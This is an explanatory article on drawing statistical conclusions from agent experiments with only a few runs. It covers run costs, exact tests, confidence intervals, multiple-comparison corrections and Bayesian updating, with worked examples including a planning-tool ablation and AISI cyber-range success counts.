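# Drawing sound conclusions from agent experiments with only a few runs

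## What a small agent experiment measures

A small agent experiment compares two or more versions of an AI agent by having each one attempt a task a few times, commonly three to ten, and counting the successes. Developers use these experiments to decide whether a new model is worth its price or a new component is worth keeping, and researchers use them to support claims in papers. Because attempts are expensive, each version gets only a few, so luck can greatly affect the results.

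An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. The harness is the program around the model, which supplies the tools, manages the context (the text the model receives at each step) and decides when work continues. Popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, as Liu and Han (2026) note in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, and most of the changes are to prompts, tools and context management. This produces a steady supply of small changes to test.

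The usual test is an ablation, in which the experimenter removes or changes one part of the agent, holds the rest fixed and measures how the score changes. Each configuration is called an arm. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve published machine-learning models from the sciences. One arm was Claude Opus with its default harness. Another added plug-in "skills" for developing research ideas, managing experiments and working through checklists. The mean improvement over the published models was 10.4% in the default arm and 20.1% with the skills.

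A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from a fresh start to a score. A sweep is one attempt at every task in a benchmark, so a sweep of a 45-task benchmark consists of 45 runs. Liu and Han use "run" to mean a whole sweep, as do many leaderboards, so a reader who assumes the wrong unit can misjudge a price or a spread "per run" by a factor of a hundred.

### What a run costs

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. At every step, the harness sends the model its instructions, its tool definitions and whatever history the harness has kept, so the bill grows with the number of steps and the amount of text sent at each one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, has measured how token use grows with task length in cybersecurity and software engineering. According to its *More compute, more capability*,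 an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

Many agent runs are still cheap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, which is under two dollars each. Longer tasks cost more. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive models of the world from video, the two most expensive models cost about $14 a run. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to an agent, reports costs of about $50 a run with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. It used subscriptions of roughly $220 a month each for GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.6, and suggests that paying by the token for the same experiments might have cost around ten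 times as much.

The cost of a run depends as much on the model as on the task. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. An attempt cost $89.9 on average with Claude Opus 4.7 and $4.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Runs can cost much more on *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with the evaluator METR, in which models rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251. A single run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

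If the agent itself trains models, each run has a hardware cost in addition to the cost of tokens. Zhong and colleagues gave every run eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours, or 96 GPU-hours. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes a price of $2.50 an hour for the older H100. At that rate, the hardware for each run costs $240, excluding tokens.

Capping the budget for each run can save money, but it also changes what the experiment measures. AISI points out that agents run out of a fixed budget first on the longest tasks, so a failure may mean only that the budget was too small. On one simulated corporate network attack, no model that AISI tested finished with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

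### How many runs studies report

Most researchers run an agent on each task only once and report the fraction solved, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). *FlyAOC* (2026) cites expense as the reason several influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench (real issues from software repositories) and WebArena, published scores with no formal statement of uncertainty. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control their own runtime, cost about $93,000 in total. Its main experiment took 3,442 attempts and about 1,700 agent-hours, yet each agent tried each task only once per requested duration. The paper acknowledges that a single task's result therefore mixes the agent's response with chance variation.

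Three runs is the next most common choice. Li and colleagues ran each model three times on each task, 756 runs in all, in a study that used about $100,000 of model inference. Epoch AI also uses three runs per task for its leaderboard. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which studies agents that work in a computer terminal, used only three because each repetition requires another full interactive session. *ORAgentBench* (2026) had three sweeps of one configuration and reported their spread only as a description, without a confidence interval, which seems appropriately cautious for three results.

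Some experiments use somewhat more runs. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), Terminal-Bench has each agent attempt each of its 89 tasks five times. AISI averaged between 5 and 15 runs per model on its network attack, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) was able to collect 52 runs for every pairing it studied because it used only one task.

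That last design shows a tradeoff that comes with every budget. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes it as breadth of coverage against depth of assessment, because money spent on repeating a task can't be spent on a different one. How to divide the budget depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

### Three questions for one table of scores

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison of two configurations on five coding tasks. After one run per task, one configuration led by 0.054, and the whole lead came from a single task with a gap of 0.300. Jarmak then ran every task three times with each configuration, and the lead shrank to 0.0035. On the task that had produced the original lead, both configurations scored 0.800 in all three runs.

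The first table accurately recorded ten runs but was a poor guide to the next ten. Such a table can serve at least three purposes, each of which requires different evidence.

The count of successes shows whether an agent did better on a task in the runs that were recorded. Usually, though, people want to know whether the agent has a higher chance of success on the task. Run-to-run noise, the variation in score between identical runs on the same task, makes that harder to tell. Some of this noise comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that this does not remove the noise.

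Predicting whether the agent would do better on similar tasks introduces a second source of luck, task-sampling noise, because a different set of tasks would have given a different score. Extra runs on the same five tasks don't reduce this noise, so Jarmak limits the conclusion to them.

Choosing which model to use depends on prices and consequences as well as success rates. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 at less than a fifth of the cost. When only the best of three attempts counted, Opus scored 0.790 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772. Three attempts by GPT-5.5 cost about $50, while one by Opus cost $90. A team that can check results cheaply and keep the best one might sensibly choose GPT-5.5, even if it is certain that its average is lower.

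### The statistical vocabulary, on a coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets eight heads. Is the coin biased?

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten fair coin tosses, 112 have at least eight heads or at least eight tails, so the p-value for eight heads is 112/1,024, or about 0.11. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and eight heads in ten tosses does not meet that threshold. Because the calculation assumes the coin is fair, the p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, though it is often misread that way.

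A confidence interval gives a range instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. If a coin lands heads in eight of ten flips, a standard method gives an interval from about 44% to 97% for its true rate of heads. That range includes both a fair coin's 50% and the rate of a coin that almost always lands heads.

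Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time is heavily biased, but ten tosses give a significant result only if at least nine land heads or at least nine land tails. With this coin, that happens about 38% of the time, so the test usually misses the bias. A non-significant result from a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that two things are equal.

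All of this leaves out what the experimenter knew beforehand. A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterward. Suppose the coin came from a drawer in which 90% of the coins are fair and the other 10% land heads 80% of the time. The prior for a biased coin is then 10%. Eight heads in ten tosses are about 6.9 times as probable with a biased coin as with a fair one, so the posterior is about 43%. If half the coins in the drawer were biased, the same tosses would give a posterior of about 87%. With so few tosses, the prior affects the conclusion nearly as much as the data do, and people who test agents seldom agree on the prior.

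### Three successes in four against one in four

In a hypothetical experiment, a developer tests whether a planning tool they built helps an agent. The agent uses the tool to write down its steps before it starts and revise them as it goes. The developer runs the agent four times with the tool and four times without it. Each run starts fresh on the same task, with the same model and the same harness apart from the tool, and either succeeds or fails.

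| Arm | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planning tool | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Without planning tool | 1 | 3 | 25% |

The raw difference is 50 percentage points. Li and colleagues paid an average of $89.9 per attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. At that price, the eight runs would have cost about $720, so the developer has some reason to want an answer without paying for eighty more.

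Statisticians and agent researchers would give this developer different advice. Some would apply an exact test, which counts the ways four successes could have fallen among eight runs and needs no large-sample approximation. Bayesians would start from a prior and report a posterior. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend Bayesian models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider conventional methods unreliable. Advocates of sequential designs would add runs until the evidence met a rule set in advance, instead of fixing the number at four. Pilditch's version stops once the estimate is precise enough.

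One option is the crossover design used in medicine, in which the same unit receives each treatment in turn. For an agent, that would mean switching the planning tool on and off repeatedly within one long task. Others would read the transcripts instead of comparing counts, to see whether the agent used its plan and whether the failed runs broke down where a plan could have helped. Li and colleagues' results support looking inside runs, because two of their models had nearly equal final scores even though one was better at producing working code and the other recovered better from setbacks. Sceptics argue that no analysis can make up for having only four runs per arm, and that the developer should either run many more or make no claim about which agent is better.

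Differences in how much identical runs vary explain much of this disagreement. If an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at a task, a few runs provide a good deal of information about its performance on that task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent had mixed results across its eight runs on only 35 of 128 tasks. When an agent's chance of success is close to 50%, four runs provide very little information.

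The camps also disagree about which tasks and agents a result applies to. Eight runs on one task might show whether planning helps on that task, but not whether it helps on other tasks or with another model. The camps also have different aims. A researcher who wants to publish the claim that planning tools help needs to limit the risk of publishing a false claim. The developer has to ship one of the two configurations whatever the p-value is, and can reasonably ask only which is more likely to work better.

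## Exact tests and intervals for a handful of runs

The usual formulas for p-values and error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Four results are too few to rely on that approximation, but few enough that anyone can list and count every possible outcome of the experiment. Supporters of exact methods argue that anyone reporting a small experiment should do this and claim only what the count supports. The developer with 3 successes in 4 runs against 1 in 4 can then give a p-value that involves no approximation.

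### Counting the ways to place four successes

The statistician Ronald Fisher devised the best-known exact test and explained it with a tea-tasting experiment, retold in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (Yates, 1984). A woman claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. In Fisher's design, she sorts eight cups, four of each kind, into two groups of four. If she puts one cup of each kind in the wrong group, her results match the developer's table, with three and one in the first row and one and three in the second.

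If the planning tool makes no difference, the four successes among the eight runs fell into the two arms by chance alone. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose which four runs succeeded. Of these, 16 put exactly three successes in the tool arm, because there are 4 ways to choose three of its four runs and 4 ways to choose one of the four runs without the tool.

| Successes with tool | Successes without tool | Ways |
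|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 36 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 |

Of the 70 ways to distribute four successes among the eight runs, 17 are at least this favourable to the tool, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.24. The tool might also have done harm, so the usual two-sided test adds the 17 results at least as lopsided in the other direction, for a p-value of 34/70, or about 0.49. If the tool had no effect, about half of all such experiments with four successes would show a gap this large or larger.

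The count is exact only if the runs are interchangeable when the tool does nothing. If the developer does all the runs with the tool on Monday, the provider updates the model that night, and the runs without the tool follow on Tuesday, any difference between the two arms could come from the update instead of the tool. Mixing the runs from both arms in random order guards against this.

### What three, four and five runs can reach

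Before running anything, we can use the same counting to find which results could be significant. The most lopsided result is a clean sweep, in which one arm always succeeds and the other always fails. Only one arrangement produces a clean sweep in each direction, so its two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of arrangements.

| Runs per arm | Arrangements | Smallest two-sided p | Narrowest results below 0.05 |
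|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | none |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 4 against 0 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 5 against 1, or 4 against 0 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 6 against 1, or 5 against 0 |

With three runs per arm, Fisher's two-sided test on pass/fail results cannot reach a p-value of 0.05. Three runs per task, as on Epoch AI's leaderboard, may be enough for an average over many tasks, but this test cannot establish a difference on any single task. A one-sided test gives a p-value of exactly 0.05 if every run passes in the arm expected to do better and every run fails in the other, but the experimenter has to choose the direction in advance.

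An experiment with four runs per arm can reach significance, but it seldom will. Every run with the planning tool would have to succeed and every run without it would have to fail. If the tool truly raised the success rate from 25% to 75%, that would happen in only about 10% of experiments. With ten runs per arm, Fisher's test would detect the same improvement about 42% of the time.

The two arms can have different numbers of runs. Three runs with the tool and six without allow 84 arrangements, so if every run with the tool beats every run without it, the one-sided p-value is 0.012. Yates prefers to double this to get a two-sided value, which gives 0.024. A developer who already has baseline runs from the same model and harness can therefore test a new component with fewer new runs. Yates illustrates the gain with a vaccine that always works, in a population where 80% of people would otherwise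 catch the disease. With five vaccinated subjects and five controls, 22% of trials miss significance, but with ten controls every trial has a one-sided p-value below 0.025.

### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

Fisher's calculation treats the total of four successes as fixed, but the eight runs could have produced any number from zero to eight. Barnard (1945), in *A New Test for 2 × 2 Tables*, proposed an exact test that allows for every total. To use it, the developer ranks all possible tables by how far apart the two arms are, assumes both arms share some success rate, and adds up the probabilities of all tables at least as extreme as the observed one. The shared rate is unknown, so the developer repeats the sum for every rate between 0 and 1 and takes the largest result as the p-value.

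When all three runs succeed in one arm and all three fail in the other, the shared success rate that gives the largest p-value is 50%. At that rate, this result has probability 1/64 and so does its reverse, so the two-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. The rule that three runs per arm can never reach 0.05 therefore holds for Fisher's test but not for every exact test.

R. D. Boschloo's 1970 test ranks the tables by their Fisher p-values, then takes the worst case over the shared rate, as Barnard's test does. Its p-value is never larger than Fisher's.

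Mehta and Senchaudhuri (2003), in *Conditional versus Unconditional Exact Tests for Comparing Two Binomials*, explain why Barnard's test has more power than Fisher's. Fisher's test fixes the total number of events across both groups, which leaves only a few possible tables, so its p-value moves in large jumps and often lands well above or below 0.05. Barnard's test allows every total, which makes the jumps smaller. In their example, 7 of 15 vaccinated people and 12 of 15 people given a placebo caught influenza. Fisher's one-sided p-value is 0.064 and Barnard's is 0.034. Barnard's advantage shrinks as samples grow.

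With only a handful of runs, the two alternatives to Fisher's test only sometimes bring more results below 0.05. At six runs per arm, 5 successes against 1 has a two-sided p-value of 0.080 by Fisher's test and 0.039 by either alternative. At four or five runs per arm, neither alternative brings any additional result below 0.05. For the developer's 3 against 1, both give 0.29 instead of 0.49, but luck could still easily produce that result.

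Critics of Fisher's test call it conservative, meaning it raises fewer false alarms than its threshold permits and therefore misses more real effects. Yates reproduces calculations by one such critic, Joseph Berkson. When both arms succeed half the time and the one-sided threshold is 5%, Fisher's test raises a false alarm in 1.1% of experiments with five runs per arm and 2.1% with ten.

Yates argues in defence that the total number of successes gives almost no information about which arm is better, so it should not count as evidence. Barnard's 1/64 is 20/64, the chance of exactly three successes in six runs, multiplied by 1/20, the chance that those three all fall in one particular arm. Only the 1/20 bears on the comparison. Barnard had accepted this argument by 1949. Yates blames the low false-alarm rate on using a fixed threshold when only a few p-values are possible, and advises authors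 to report the p-value they obtained.

Statisticians still disagree about which exact test to use. Fay and Hunsberger (2017) reviewed exact methods for comparing two samples and concluded that no single one has every desirable property. For independent agent runs with a fixed number in each arm, Boschloo's test seems a sensible default, since it limits false alarms whatever the true success rate and never gives a larger p-value than Fisher's. The developer needs to choose the test before seeing the results, because trying all three and reporting the smallest p-value removes the limit on false alarms.

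### Using partial progress

A pass-or-fail count treats a run that failed at the last step the same as one that failed at the first. If the task has a partial-progress score, a permutation test applies the counting method of Fisher's exact test to those scores.

Suppose the developer's task has ten checkpoints. The runs with the tool passed 10, 10, 10 and 6, and the runs without it passed 10, 5, 4 and 3. The success counts are still three and one, but the totals are 36 and 22 checkpoints. If the tool has no effect, all 70 ways of splitting these eight scores into two groups of four were equally likely. Five of them give the tool arm 36 or more, and another five give the other arm 36 or more. The p-value is 10/70, or 0.14, compared with 0.49 for the success counts.

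Using scores does not increase the number of arrangements, so three runs per arm still cannot give a p-value below 0.10. Pairing the runs changes that number. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of how to train teams of agents, had at most five runs per method on one benchmark. It reports no test there because five pairs allow only 32 arrangements, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.0625.

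The experimenter also has to choose how to score the runs in advance. Showing that one agent makes more progress than another doesn't show that it succeeds more often, because an agent may reliably get further through a task without ever finishing it.

### Intervals for a success rate

A confidence interval shows the developer how good each version might be, which the p-value of 0.49 does not, and it can also be computed by counting. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every success rate consistent with the data. For 3 successes in 4 runs, its lower end is 19%, the rate at which three or more successes would have a 2.5% chance. Its upper end is 99%, the rate at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Whatever the true rate is, intervals computed this way contain it at least 95% of the time.

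The guarantee makes the intervals wide. The Wilson interval is an approximation that is usually narrower. For an observed success rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The textbook interval is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). Wilson's interval, by contrast, pulls the centre towards 50% and keeps the ends between 0 and 1.

| Result | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Textbook |
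|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% | 30% to 95% | 33% to 117% |
| 1 of 4 | 1% to 81% | 5% to 70% | −17% to 67% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 2% to 58% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 30% to 90% |

The textbook formula is least reliable when every run has the same outcome. After ten failures in ten runs, it gives an interval of zero width, as though the agent could never succeed. But an agent with a true success rate of r fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − r)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until r reaches about 26%. Ten straight failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26% with one-sided 95% confidence, and five rule out only rates above about 45%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 straight failures.

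Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often different intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results). Even with 100 results, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is far larger with three results. With rates drawn this way, half of all three-result datasets are all successes or all failures, and for these the textbook interval has zero width and always misses the true rate.

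The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to see how much their average varies, also did badly. If all four runs succeed, every resample will also contain four successes. Wilson intervals and Bayesian credible intervals came close to their nominal 95% coverage, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. They also tested the interval that matches Fisher's test, an interval for the ratio of the two arms' odds of success. It was infinitely wide in 43.5% of datasets with three results per arm and in 17% of those with ten.

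These coverage figures are averages over many true rates, so coverage at a particular rate can be lower. If an agent's true success rate is 96%, the Wilson interval from four runs contains it in only 85% of experiments, because a single failure lowers the upper end to 95%. Someone who wants coverage guaranteed whatever their agent's true rate should use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is wider.

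Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also favours Wilson intervals for pass rates and warns against the bootstrap below 100 results, based on simulations with 15 to 100 test items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cutoff is partly for convenience, and exact methods do not need one because they remain valid even at four runs, although the intervals are then wide because four runs can establish little.

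### The cyber-range counts

AISI's simulated network attack, a 32-step task called "The Last Ones", has produced counts of this size. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a version saved during development, finished the task in 3 of 10 runs. It was the first model to finish, so Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which also had ten runs each, scored 0 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

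These counts alone don't show that the later checkpoint improved on the earlier one, because two equally capable checkpoints could easily have produced the same gap. There are 167,960 ways to place nine successes among twenty runs, and 31,060 of them give the earlier checkpoint three or fewer. Doubling that share gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37, and Barnard's test gives about 0.26. AISI has other evidence of improvement, since the later checkpoint also finished a second range that the earlier one had not.

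The difference between the later checkpoint and Opus 4.6 is much clearer. Six successes can be distributed among twenty runs in 38,760 ways, and 420 of these put all six in the same arm, so the two-sided p-value for 6 of 10 against 0 of 10 is 420/38,760, or 0.011. The Clopper-Pearson intervals for the two results still overlap, because one ends at 31% and the other starts at 26%, so checking whether error bars overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference.

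The earlier checkpoint finished 3 of 10 runs and Opus 4.6 finished 0 of 10. The p-value for this difference is 0.21. The checkpoint was still the first model to finish, which is a fact about the recorded runs and needs no test. Its three completions prove that it can do the task, but they are weak evidence that Opus 4.6 would not have finished once or twice in another ten runs.

### When the result is not significant

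A p-value of 0.37 does not show that the two checkpoints are equally good. Yates complained in 1984 that fixed thresholds had encouraged people to treat an effect that an experiment fails to establish as one that does not exist. An interval for the difference helps prevent this mistake. Robert Newcombe's method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a better alternative to the textbook formula, builds one from the two Wilson intervals. For 6 of 10 against 3 of 10, the interval runs from 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better. For the developer's planning tool, it runs from 14 points worse to 79 points better. Both intervals are far too wide to show that nothing changed.

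It is easy to find agent research that treats a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of language models playing video games, compared agents with and without a record of their recent moves. None of the 55 comparisons was significant after correction, and the paper suggests from this that the bottleneck is spatial reasoning, not memory. But many of the cells held only five to ten runs. With five runs per arm, Fisher's test would detect a jump in the win rate from 25% to 75% only 24% of the time, even before correction. Memory could therefore matter a good deal in some of these games without producing a significant result.

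To argue that a component makes no important difference, an experimenter needs to name the smallest difference that would matter and show that the whole interval lies between minus and plus that amount. A few runs are rarely enough to show this. Even if both arms succeed in all ten of their runs, Newcombe's interval extends 28 percentage points either side of zero.

The raw counts can also help explain why a test showed no significant difference. The p-value is 1 whether both arms succeed in all four runs or both fail in all four. If both arms always succeed, the task was too easy for the tool to improve the success rate, and a harder task would be more informative. If both arms always fail, the tool was at least not enough to make the agent reliable.

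### Correcting for several arms

Every p-value so far describes a single comparison that the experimenter chose in advance. Developers often test several components together, and each additional comparison is another chance for a component to look better by luck.

Choosing the best and worst results to compare also raises the chance of a false alarm. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a pilot study of language models on Indian languages and culture, five models each answered five questions in each of six task modules. The study applied Fisher's test to the best and worst models in each module and made no correction because it considered the tests descriptive. Suppose all five models have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Two models chosen beforehand would differ significantly about 2% of the time, but the best and worst would do so about 15% of the time. Over six modules, the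 chance of at least one false alarm is about 62%.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm across a family of comparisons at or below 5%. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the smallest must be no greater than 0.05/m, the next no greater than 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The experimenter stops at the first p-value that fails and treats that comparison and all remaining ones as not significant. The Bonferroni correction holds every p-value to 0.05/m, so an experimenter using Holm finds every difference that Bonferroni would find, and sometimes more, with the same protection against false alarms. The Holm correction also works when several arms share one baseline, which makes their results depend on each other.

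In AISI's counts, comparing the later Mythos checkpoint with the four other models gives p-values of 0.011 against each of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 0.37 against each of the earlier checkpoint and GPT-5.5. The thresholds, applied from the smallest p-value to the largest, are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Both 0.011s are below their thresholds, but the first 0.37 is not, so the procedure stops there. If the plan had been to compare all ten pairs among the five models, the first threshold would have been 0.005 and no comparison would have passed. The experimenter therefore has to decide which comparisons matter before seeing the results.

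For comparisons between all pairs, Arawjo recommends a refinement by Juliet Shaffer. It uses the fact that some combinations of equalities and differences are impossible. For example, if A equals B and B equals C, then A cannot differ from C. This allows looser thresholds after the first rejection, but the first threshold stays the same.

With very few runs, correcting for multiple comparisons can make significance unattainable. The smallest p-value from four runs per arm is 0.029, which is above the first threshold for two comparisons, 0.025. Five runs per arm can reach significance with up to six comparisons. *GVGAI-LLM* made 697 comparisons between pairs of models, with five runs per cell, and found none significant. It used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a less strict method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Even with this method,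 if all 697 comparisons are treated as one family, no pair could pass unless, in at least 111 pairs, every run of one model beat every run of the other.

Corrections like Holm's do not account for a developer who checks the p-value after every run and stops when it looks good. That requires a sequential design. With a fixed number of runs, it is better to compare fewer arms. Twenty runs allow one comparison with ten runs per arm, or a baseline and four variants with four runs each. In the second plan, a variant would not reach significance after the Holm correction even if all its runs succeeded and all the baseline runs failed.

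## Bayesian updating from a handful of runs

If an agent succeeds in 3 of 4 runs with a planning tool and 1 of 4 without it, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.49, and the developer can't claim a significant difference. Bayesians think stopping there wastes the data, because every run carries some information. They would use the runs to update a belief stated beforehand, by an amount that follows from probability theory. Eight runs won't settle whether the tool helps, but someone who first thought it equally likely to help or harm now has reason to lean towards thinking it helps.

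### Updating a success rate

The usual way to state a belief about an agent's unknown success rate θ is a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). The numbers a and b set its shape. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning every success rate is equally plausible, while Beta(5, 5) peaks at 50%.

If the success rate is θ, the probability of a particular sequence of s successes and f failures is θ^s × (1−θ)^f. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times this probability. With a Beta(a, b) prior, that product is proportional to θ^(a+s−1) × (1−θ)^(b+f−1), so the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + f). Updating only means adding the successes to a and the failures to b. The posterior mean is (a + s)/(a + b + s + f), so the prior has the same weight as a + b imaginary runs.

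With flat priors, the developer's posteriors are Beta(4, 2) for the agent with the planning tool and Beta(2, 4) for the agent without it. Their means are 67% and 33%, closer together than the raw rates of 75% and 25%. A 95% credible interval contains the success rate with 95% probability, given the prior and the data. Here the intervals are 28% to 95% and 5% to 72%, almost the same as the Wilson intervals.

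The two posteriors also give the probability that the tool raises the success rate. If the rate with the tool is x, the probability that the rate without it is lower is 1 − (1−x)^5 − 5x(1−x)^4. Averaging this over the Beta(4, 2) posterior for x gives 1 − 1/42 − 5/63 = 113/126, or about 0.90. Bowyer and colleagues estimate such probabilities with a few lines of code that draw 2,000 values from each posterior and count how often one exceeds the other.

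The posterior probability that the tool helps is already 0.83 after one success with the tool and one failure without it, although Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1. Luck can also produce high values. If the tool does nothing and the agent solves the task half the time, the probability will still be 0.90 or above in 14% of such experiments.

### Difference against no difference

Two separate flat priors assign zero probability to the tool having no effect, because two rates drawn independently from a continuous range are never exactly equal. An analyst who thinks the tool may have no effect can use a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

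Suppose one arm succeeds in 3 of 4 runs and the other in 1 of 4. If the arms have separate success rates, each with an independent flat prior, every count from 0 to 4 is equally probable in each arm, so the probability of this result is 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.04. If both arms share one success rate θ, each of the 16 sequences of outcomes that give these counts has probability θ^4 × (1−θ)^4, which averages 1/630 over a flat prior on θ. The probability of the result is then 16/630, or about 0.025. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.04/0.025, or about 1.6, in favour of a difference.

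That is not much evidence. Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, repeat the customary labels for Bayes factors: 1 to 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. They advise, however, reading the Bayes factor as a continuous measure.

A Bayes factor multiplies the reader's prior odds. If a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the effect is real, or 20%, the Bayes factor of 1.575 raises the odds to 1.575 to 4, or 28%. A reader who starts at even odds ends at 61%. The 0.90 is the probability that the tool helps if it makes any difference, so the first reader can split the 28% into about 25% that the tool helps and 3% that it harms, leaving 72% that it does nothing.

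No choice of alternative could make the evidence strong. Even the one that fits the table best, a rate of 75% with the tool and 25% without it, makes the data only 2.8 times as probable as a shared rate of 50% does, and no one could have justified choosing it before the experiment. *Bayesian Calibration of p‐Values from Fisher's Exact Test* (Ott and Held, 2019) studies similar limits for two-by-two tables and relates them to Fisher's p-values.

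### Why the p-value gives a different impression

The same eight runs give the developer a p-value of 0.49, a probability of 0.90 and a Bayes factor of 1.6. These numbers measure different things. The p-value is calculated assuming that the tool has no effect, whereas the 0.90 is only the probability that the effect is in a particular direction, assuming that there is one.

The fairest comparison is between the one-sided p-value, 0.24, and the posterior probability that the tool makes things worse, 0.10. Patricia Altham showed in 1969 that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with an odd prior, and Bowyer and colleagues use this result to explain why the test is so cautious. For the developer's table, the prior is Beta(0, 1) with the tool and Beta(1, 0) without it, which amounts to presuming that the agent always fails with the tool and always succeeds without it. Adding the data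 gives Beta(3, 2) and Beta(2, 3), and the probability that the tool makes things worse is then 17/70, exactly Fisher's one-sided value. Compared with the flat-prior analysis, Fisher's test in effect removes one success from the tool arm and one failure from the other. This would make little difference in an experiment with eight hundred runs, but here it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.24.

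The p-value alone does not determine the Bayes factor. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) plots 39 published comparisons of two proportions and finds no clear relationship between the one-sided p-value and the Bayes factor. A p-value depends only on what the no-difference hypothesis predicts, whereas a Bayes factor also depends on what the alternative predicts, which the experimenter has to specify. Once the experimenter has chosen a prior, a formula in the same paper uses the p-value and sample size to come close to the Bayes factors in those 39 comparisons.

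### Do flat priors expect too much?

Flat priors assume that large effects are common, even though they look neutral. If the two success rates are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average gap between them is 33 percentage points, and one component in four changes the success rate by more than 50 points, which few developers' tools do.

Dablander and colleagues prefer a prior on the difference in log odds, where the log odds of a rate θ are log(θ/(1−θ)). Their default is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. It favours modest differences and links the two arms, so if the agent succeeds 10% of the time without the tool, a rate near 10% with the tool becomes more plausible. For the planning tool, this prior lowers the Bayes factor from 1.6 to about 1.2. It also lowers the probability that the tool helps, given that there is a difference, from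 0.90 to about 0.80. The reader who started at 20% now ends at 23%.

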